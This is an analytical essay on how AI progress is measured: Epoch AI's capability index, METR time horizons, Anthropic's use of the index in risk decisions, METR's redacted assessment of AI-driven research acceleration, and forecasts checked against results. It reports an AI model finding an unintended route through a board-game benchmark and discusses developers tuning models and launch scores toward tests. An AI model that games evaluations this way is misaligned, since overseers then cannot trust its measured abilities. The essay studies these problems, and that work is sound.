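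All these paces also depend on the choice of curve, which sets the spacing of the scale. Suppose the best score on a test goes from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. On the logistic curve, progress speeds up slightly, with the second year's gain about 12% larger than the first. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, progress would slow sharply, with the second gain half the first.

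Ho and colleagues tried a straight-line version, cut off at 0% and 100%, and found that it predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. They compared the two on accuracy, so it is unclear how much the straight-line version would change the bend in 2024. The choice matters little while the best models score in the middle of the range on enough hard tests, because the logistic curve is nearly straight there too. It matters more for the newest models, which are close to the ceiling on tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4.

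*General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI ability, makes a similar objection by comparing the index with IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, because the intervals come from modelling assumptions. The index's intervals don't always match users' impressions either. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the later step was about 1.6 times as large. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable, and add that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

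The mix of benchmarks can also affect how much the index accelerates. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got a pace between 10 and 15 points a year in nearly all cases. This suggests that the average pace doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included, but it doesn't test the change in pace. Also, a random selection from a list with a lot of mathematics and reasoning will usually have a lot of both. An index with more tests like WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, might accelerate less.

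How Epoch AI divides up its tests also affects the index, because splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. FrontierMath, for example, counts as two tests for a model that has taken all its tiers.

METR's time horizons have also started growing faster, and they don't depend on how the ECI spaces its scores. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because the ECI now includes METR's results and both draw heavily on programming. There is good evidence that the best models have improved faster on mathematics and programming tests since 2024, but the claim that general ability is improving twice as fast depends more on the ECI's scale being right.

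### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes indices for single subjects. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The mathematics and software indices use only benchmarks that are already in the general ECI. A model gets a subject index only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that subject's benchmarks.

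The model that leads the general index may not lead every subject index. In Lee's September figures, Astra led the general index by two points and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Someone using the general index to choose a model for programming would have picked Astra, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher in software.

These figures can't show whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at software, or has improved faster at it, because Epoch AI scales each subject's scores to match the general index. If every model improved at mathematics, the typical mathematics score would still be close to the typical general score. Astra's scores of 170 and 164 mean only that it is unusually strong in mathematics for a model at its general level.

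The cybersecurity index includes many tests that are not in the general one. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the cybersecurity index in October. Epoch AI advises caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

### How well the index predicts other scores

The main argument for a single number is that it lets a model's results on some tests help predict its results on others. This would not work well if models' skills were unrelated. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates of general capability explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25. Some agreement was inevitable, because the estimates were partly based on scores from those benchmarks.

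METR's time horizons gave a fairer test, because they were not among the paper's 38 benchmarks. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so combining benchmarks added information. Repeating this check with the current index would provide weaker evidence, since METR's results now go into it.

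The prediction errors also differ by model family. Claude models do better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers account for most of the variation between models. The first roughly measures general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

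An index that predicts benchmark scores well may not predict how well models do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own tasks, and both fell short of the organisation's standard for its employees.

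## How AI developers use these benchmarks in training and product launches

AI companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and at least one uses Epoch AI's index to help decide how risky a new model is. Companies may also train their models towards a test, which makes the score a poorer guide to the models' other abilities. They publish their launch claims and risk decisions but rarely disclose that they have trained towards a test, so outsiders have to infer it from patterns in the scores.

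### Scores in launch announcements

FrontierMath has featured in OpenAI's launches since the company announced o3. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (11 December 2025) opens with a table of ten results, two of them from FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3, up from 31.0% for GPT-5.1, and 14.6% on Tier 4, up from 12.5%. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so the gain there is one extra problem. OpenAI claimed a record for Tiers 1 to 3 but not for Tier 4.

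Nine months later, OpenAI put FrontierMath Tier 4 in the opening lines of its GPT-6 Astra announcement and rounded the score from 97.6% to 98%. The science section quotes Epoch AI's Greg Burnham: "end of one era, start of another". His remark may well be fair, but by quoting it, OpenAI put the head of an independent testing team into its sales material.

The same announcement listed rivals' scores, some of which changed repeatedly after it was published. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Claude Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then was 83% the next day. On a test of 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved. Astra's score stayed the same, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 10 points to 20 and then to 15. OpenAI later restored the 87.8% score. The company told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the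 exact model version, the scaffold and the run.

OpenAI also reports the highest score its model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. If five settings were equally good and each result varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting the best of the five would add about 3.5 points on average. The choice of scaffold can affect the score far more. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred scaffold and 63% with the standard one.

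Independent results also get publicity at launches. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's Tier 4 scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (88%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (about 75%), both run on Epoch AI's standard scaffold. Epoch AI itself compared Google's Gemini 4 Argon with other models. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that it scored 166 on the ECI, level with Fable 5.1 and closer to the best models than any Gemini since February.

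The score tables in OpenAI's two announcements include neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon, probably because of timing. OpenAI has the FrontierMath problems and can test a model on them before launch, but calculating the ECI requires results from several benchmarks, and METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public.

### The ECI in Anthropic's risk decisions

Anthropic began using its own version of the ECI in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The company had to decide whether the model could double the pace of AI progress. Its recent models had already passed nearly all the automated tests it once used to rule out this ability, so it looked for a change in the slope of the ECI trend instead.

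The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the record-setting models, but it sets the bend at a particular model. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

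The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models. With the bend at the most recent of the three, only Mythos Preview comes after it. For example, if earlier models gained 10 points a year and a new one gains 5 points in three months, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 2. If the new score could be off by 3 points either way, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

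Anthropic accepted that its models had improved faster but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of improvement. Staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research. The trend also reflected help from earlier models rather than Mythos Preview, which had not yet contributed to a successor. When Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries, it found that the contributions were smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind.

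The remaining argument started from an estimate by technical staff that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 40-fold gain that doubles progress implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed progress up by only about 30%. This conclusion depends heavily on the exponent, since at 0.5 a fourfold gain would double progress.

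Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of the officer responsible for its safety policy, who thought the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The index therefore prompted an investigation but did not determine its outcome. That is a sensible use of such an uncertain number, but outsiders could not check the most direct evidence because Anthropic considered the research details too sensitive to publish.

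The index stayed in use at Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a section on the AECI trajectory in its contents. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its November model, but Mowshowitz (2026) rejected it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cited METR's estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three.

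Developers also use METR's work in these decisions, though not always as a time horizon. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It judged the model "roughly on-trend", which is only mildly reassuring because the trend is so steep. It also judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

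In its Astra announcement, OpenAI based its main risk rating, "Critical" for cybersecurity, on evidence other than the forecasting groups' benchmarks. The tests it described for that rating measure hacking skills.

### Signs that a developer has optimised for a test

A rising score can have several causes, and they predict different results on other tasks.

| Cause of a higher score | New tasks of the same kind | Different kinds of work |
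|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions or answers | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Training on similar tasks | Gain | Little gain |
| Broader improvement | Gain | Gain |

New tasks can reveal that a benchmark's tasks leaked into a model's training data, but detecting training aimed narrowly at the benchmark requires different kinds of tasks. A developer's training records would provide more direct evidence of either problem, though companies seldom publish them.

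OpenAI worried that the model Astra had already seen the known software flaws used in ExploitBench, a hacking test, so it built a second version for comparison, using flaws from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the recent flaws. Exposure to the older flaws may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Astra led Sol by 34 points on the new version, compared with 22 on the old one, so better recall of old flaws does not fully explain its improvement over Sol.

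Meta's Llama 4 offers more direct evidence of a developer managing its scores. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. FrontierMath's held-out problems rule out wholesale memorisation, but subtler tuning could easily go undetected.

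### Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's public tasks

METR's task suite allows a similar check because some of its tasks are public. In version 1.1, the public tasks are one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, or about 15% of the total. Each public listing includes a request that developers not train on the tasks. In March 2026, METR recalculated its horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%.

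Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 40% shorter, at 7 hours 11 minutes, on the private tasks alone. To find the cause, METR looked at the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed at least once.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a chat model | 0% | 100% |
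| RE-Bench: fast inference in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Four of the five large improvements are on RE-Bench. These are all eight-hour tasks, so near-perfect results on them strongly affect the long end of the curve.

METR asked Anthropic about the results, and the company said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. These tasks are optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation problems in Anthropic's tests. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that the gap mainly showed how much a few tasks can move a time horizon.

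The evidence supports METR's view but doesn't settle the question. If Opus 4.6 had memorised all the public tasks, it should have solved the local research task, but it failed every time. That is only one task, however, and Opus 4.5 had already mastered 28 of the 34 public tasks, so a leak could have noticeably improved results on only a few. METR's checks also could not detect whether Anthropic had trained on similar optimisation problems, and Anthropic's denial did not cover that possibility.

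Using the private-only figure changes the short-term trend far more than the long-term one. From the March 2023 GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 138 days using all tasks and 153 days using the private-only figure, assuming GPT-4's horizon stays at 3.5 minutes. Over the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the private-only figure lengthens the doubling time from two months to nearly five. A forecaster who saw the February result as a sudden acceleration was relying heavily on a handful of public tasks.

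### How a trend can bend without a leak

Suppose AI time horizons on all software work have been doubling every seven months, and developers then put more of their training into tasks that a program can score. Horizons on those tasks start doubling every four months, while those on other work keep doubling every seven. A test suite made of automatically scored tasks will show a sharp acceleration, even though no question has leaked and every success is genuine.

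The steeper line is accurate for the trained tasks but too steep for the rest. After three years, horizons would be 512 times longer on the scored tasks but only 35 times longer on other work. The line can be wrong even for the scored tasks if the new training gives a single large boost. The doubling time would then return to seven months once developers had used up the easy gains, and a forecast made during the boost would give dates that are too early.

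Developers train for particular kinds of work. In its announcement, OpenAI credits Astra's office skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional tests, against 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it barely improved on LifeSciBench, a biology test (60.3% against 59.9%). Targeted training would produce this pattern, though the tests may also differ in how quickly they show improvement. OpenAI described GPT-5.2's advances as transferable reasoning, "not task-specific tricks", and cited its FrontierMath score alongside. One mathematics score can't support that claim, which requires evidence of gains on work the company did not train for.

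Training of this kind produces real ability whenever the test resembles work that people want done. Making machine-learning programs run faster is part of an AI developer's job, so Opus 4.6's RE-Bench results are relevant to how much AI can speed up AI research. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can manage a vague project for a week. METR (2026) made this distinction in November, when it called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

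Anthropic's AECI has a related weakness because the company builds it mostly from benchmarks it tracks internally, and it acknowledges that this selection affects the result. Staff are likely to work hardest on the abilities they track, so the index may rise faster than general ability. Overestimating progress at least tends to make a risk assessment more cautious.

### Epoch AI's change to its board-game test

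GPT-6 Astra found an unintended way through EBR-bench, a board-game test Epoch AI uses to measure whether models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records that a rule change closed this route on 22 September 2026. Epoch AI replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the new rules, which also apply to Astra's published score. Epoch AI kept older models' scores after checking that the change made no significant difference to several models other than Astra.

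Epoch AI called Astra's approach legitimate, and its best human player had used it too. But Epoch AI wanted the test to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". The reasoning is sound, and Epoch AI documented the rule change clearly. Still, it decided what should count after seeing which model had succeeded, and the change removed an unusually large jump from its chart. Someone could reasonably argue that a test of learning should reward finding a powerful strategy. Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models under the old rules, but it will leave those results off the chart and cover only the notable ones in separate articles. Publishing both scores side by side would let forecasters choose which to use.

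### The case for adoption

Developers' interest in a test also gives its makers money and access they would struggle to get otherwise. Epoch AI argues that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more influence. OpenAI paid for the first FrontierMath problems and then commissioned harder ones. Demand for hard tests remains high. Anthropic's system card describes the shortage of benchmarks at the level of the best models as a bottleneck, and METR said in June that it would need more very hard tasks to find Mythos 5's limits.

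Early access gives forecasters data they could not otherwise get. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a staff interview, and ten business days of access that included the model's visible reasoning. METR received no payment. A company that already uses a measure in its own decisions has more reason to provide early access and data, and to point out when the measure stops working.

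When a launch announcement opens with a benchmark score, the developer's research teams have a strong incentive to train models to score higher on that benchmark. Adoption therefore helps forecasters most when the tester keeps some tasks private, adds new ones regularly and gives every developer the same access. The original FrontierMath problems don't meet the last condition because OpenAI, whose funding made the test possible, owns them.

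## METR's assessment inside Anthropic: access and redaction

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

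### What METR could see

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and complained that its evidence on this subject was too thin. METR found that a staff survey about using AI for research was little help in judging the risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It asked for better surveys and for measures that would give earlier warning.

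METR received much more information for the autumn study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw measurements from different stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

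Benchmark scores for unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. A model can help with research from that day, which may be long before its public release. An outsider who plots scores against release dates will place some models too late and miss those that are never released.

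METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question.

### The measured increase

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

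METR published several ranges, which are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| AECI slope, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI slope, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
| AECI slope, all developers' models | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic removed |

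The alternative analyses matter most for anyone who has only the public evidence. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore shows that progress has probably sped up, but not that the pace has doubled. METR needed its other evidence to support that claim, and even with that evidence the team was not unanimous.

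METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' inflated scores could have made the earlier part of the combined trend too steep, and Anthropic's own figure would better reflect real ability.

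All of these estimates apply to well-specified tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers. Summaries can easily omit this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. However, the faster period had already begun by November 2025, a year before the assessment.

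### A steeper trend or a single jump

Anthropic's scores jumped with its Mythos models, the first of which it announced in April 2026. A single jump can make a fitted line steeper even if progress before and after it is no faster than usual. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart, first with no trend lines and then with different groups of models.

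dprkay found that one version, with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before, matched the points quite well. Because a new model takes time to affect research, dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, which raised the ratio to 1.69.

As a simplified example, suppose that models used to gain 15 points a year, that they gained 28.5 in the year after October 2025, and that Mythos arrived four months into that year. Three different patterns of progress during the year could produce that same 28.5-point gain.

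| History | Gained steadily in the first year | Jump | Gain predicted for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace rises to 1.9 times the old one | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 21.3 | 7.2 | 24.5 |
| Jump, then the old pace | 15 | 13.5 | 15 |

The first two forecasts are fairly close. The third is about half as large, so a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the pace changed at all apart from the jump.

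The unreleased models provide the best evidence on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support an explanation with one jump and no other change. He thinks that explanation fails once the newer internal models are included, which also raises the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump with no later change in pace. Outsiders can refit the trend line to these models' scores, but they can't test the models.

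Anthropic's recent models other than Mythos improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At these rates the other models would soon overtake Mythos, so if Mythos remains the stronger family, at least one of the rates must be temporary. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's outputs.

dprkay's overall guess is that Anthropic's pace has only recently reached twice the old rate and was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. This is close to METR's view of October but implies that the trend is still bending upwards. It is also one person's reading of a small number of uncertain points, and dprkay allows that the apparent pattern could be noise.

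### How much of the increase AI caused

The slope alone doesn't establish what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which removes one obvious explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain.

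If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR's range for the ratio of new pace to old runs from 1.3 to 3, so the same 80% could mean that AI adds anywhere from 0.24 to 1.6 times the old pace.

The published evidence on the cause comes largely from Anthropic's staff. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. A second researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, two of whom mentioned hiring. The staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

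In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this very little weight. People can misjudge their own productivity, and faster coding doesn't shorten a training run. In April, Anthropic had assumed that staff would need to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. On that assumption, a 12-fold gain would speed progress up by about 60%, close to the speedup METR attributes to AI. But the agreement could easily be luck, since the polls were so rough and nobody has tested the assumption.

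METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the 80% mostly represents AI helping people do research faster.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration makes it more likely that better models will keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, whether or not AI's labour caused it. If AI's labour doubled the pace while compute grew no faster than before, he argues, that suggests AI can add a lot of useful research labour, and a shortage of computing power can't be as strict a limit on research as some economists think. If AI's labour was not responsible, ordinary research effort must have become more productive than he had expected, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. He considers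 the overall evidence for such a feedback loop real but far from overwhelming.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. In line with the transparency approach it published in October 2026, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend heavily on it. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

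METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had to keep some descriptions vague because describing the withheld evidence clearly would have revealed confidential information.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see a chart of index scores for the claim that models are improving faster. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must largely take METR's word that no obvious bottleneck will stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. That is probably the finding forecasters would most like to use. One Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the faster improvement appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor",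 so readers can tell that the researcher disagrees with METR's emphasis but can't see the reason.

METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may be true, but an outside check would help most with private evidence that needs so much interpretation.

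METR's earlier publications lost less to redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any of its text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report. By November, METR had better terms and saw far more sensitive data, but it could publish much less of the important information.

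### What the access was worth

METR's access produced information that Anthropic had not published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

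That difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers could not have told from the public report how close the judgement was.

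Some facts make it easier to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not aiming for a result it had already forecast. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, but it criticised them anyway, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

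Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued for a stricter standard, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that companies would need to redact some material to protect their intellectual property. The November assessment falls well short of her standard on the most important evidence, though METR was open about where it did so.

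Anthropic has not offered outsiders a way to verify METR's work. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made the work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off". Anthropic's agreement does not independently confirm the conclusions, because the company supplied the data and was already calling for the industry to slow down. A second evaluator bound by the same promise of secrecy could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, a subpoena of the company by the US Congress.

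## Forecasts scored against the forecasters' own measurements

Nobody can check a forecast that AI will replace human researchers in 2032 until that year is close. People can test forecasters' expectations within months by asking them to predict the highest METR time horizon or Epoch AI index score on a given date. But some of these forecasters work for the organisations that publish the results.

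### Forecasts that failed within months

In April 2025, a month after METR announced its trend, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the model behind the scenario's dates. The model predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's trend to the horizon such a system would need.

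In one version of the extension, each doubling took less time than the one before. That curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. To match the curve, the record would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. It fell far short, as Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record at the end of the year, reached 4 hours 49 minutes only at 50% success.

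ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, against 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress had sped up but not by much. Respondents to the survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 also expected too much, with a median forecast for SWE-bench Verified seven points above the result.

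### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Cotra later explained that she had assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the trend had sped up.

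She also started the count in January, although Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November. Counting from its release leaves about 13 months:

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 | 18 hours |
| 5.7 months | Implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 4 months | Models from 2024 and 2025 | 48 hours |
| 3.5 months | Models from 2025 only | 66 hours |

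The value in the third row is above Cotra's 80th percentile, so she gave less than a 20% chance that the pace of the previous two years, which METR had already published, would continue. She later wrote that she would have done better to extrapolate from the last year than from the last seven.

Three weeks after Cotra's forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February would grow to 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. But the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, as METR calculated after allowing for noise in the human times, the same pace would lead to 22 hours, and her January forecast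 looks fine.

METR's November update estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, which is at Cotra's 80th percentile and, on a logarithmic scale, closer to her first forecast than to her second. The second could still prove more accurate, because Astra came out in September and a doubling time of 3.6 months would take the record to about 80 hours by the end of December. METR also changed its tasks in November, which will make the scores for both forecasts less reliable.

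Cotra's earlier report had helped inspire the time-horizon measurement, and in March she described METR as the place "where I now work". That wording suggests a recent move but doesn't settle whether she had joined by 14 January. Her forecast shows no sign of inside knowledge. It was lower than the evidence supported because she gave too little weight to public figures.

### What METR's own staff expected

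In late 2025, when METR's latest record time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR researcher asked colleagues how long the best horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. The researcher who asked the question later contributed to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

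Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the staff's median at about 22 hours, close to Cotra's 24. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve on that scale, they gave roughly a 20% chance to anything over 40 hours, as Cotra did. So people who built the test anticipated the pace of 2026 no better than Cotra did, though a poll this small and informal is weak evidence about their forecasting skill.

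The poll surprised outsiders. One reader pointed out that reaching 20 hours would take nearly three doublings, while a seven-month pace allowed fewer than two. The reader guessed that METR's forthcoming results for newer models would explain why its staff expected more. METR then published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above the previous record. An outsider betting against METR's staff could not have ruled out that they relied on unpublished runs, though nothing indicates that they did, and public data from 2024 and 2025 were enough to justify their answers.

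Staff can also affect the answer itself, because they decide which suspicious runs count as cheating and when an estimate is ready. METR updates its results page "periodically whenever we have new measurements to share", so results from a test that ends in mid-December could appear on the chart before or after a question closes. Staff also have a less obvious influence because they choose the tasks. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR wrote that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Its expectations about progress therefore help determine which tasks are later used to measure that progress.

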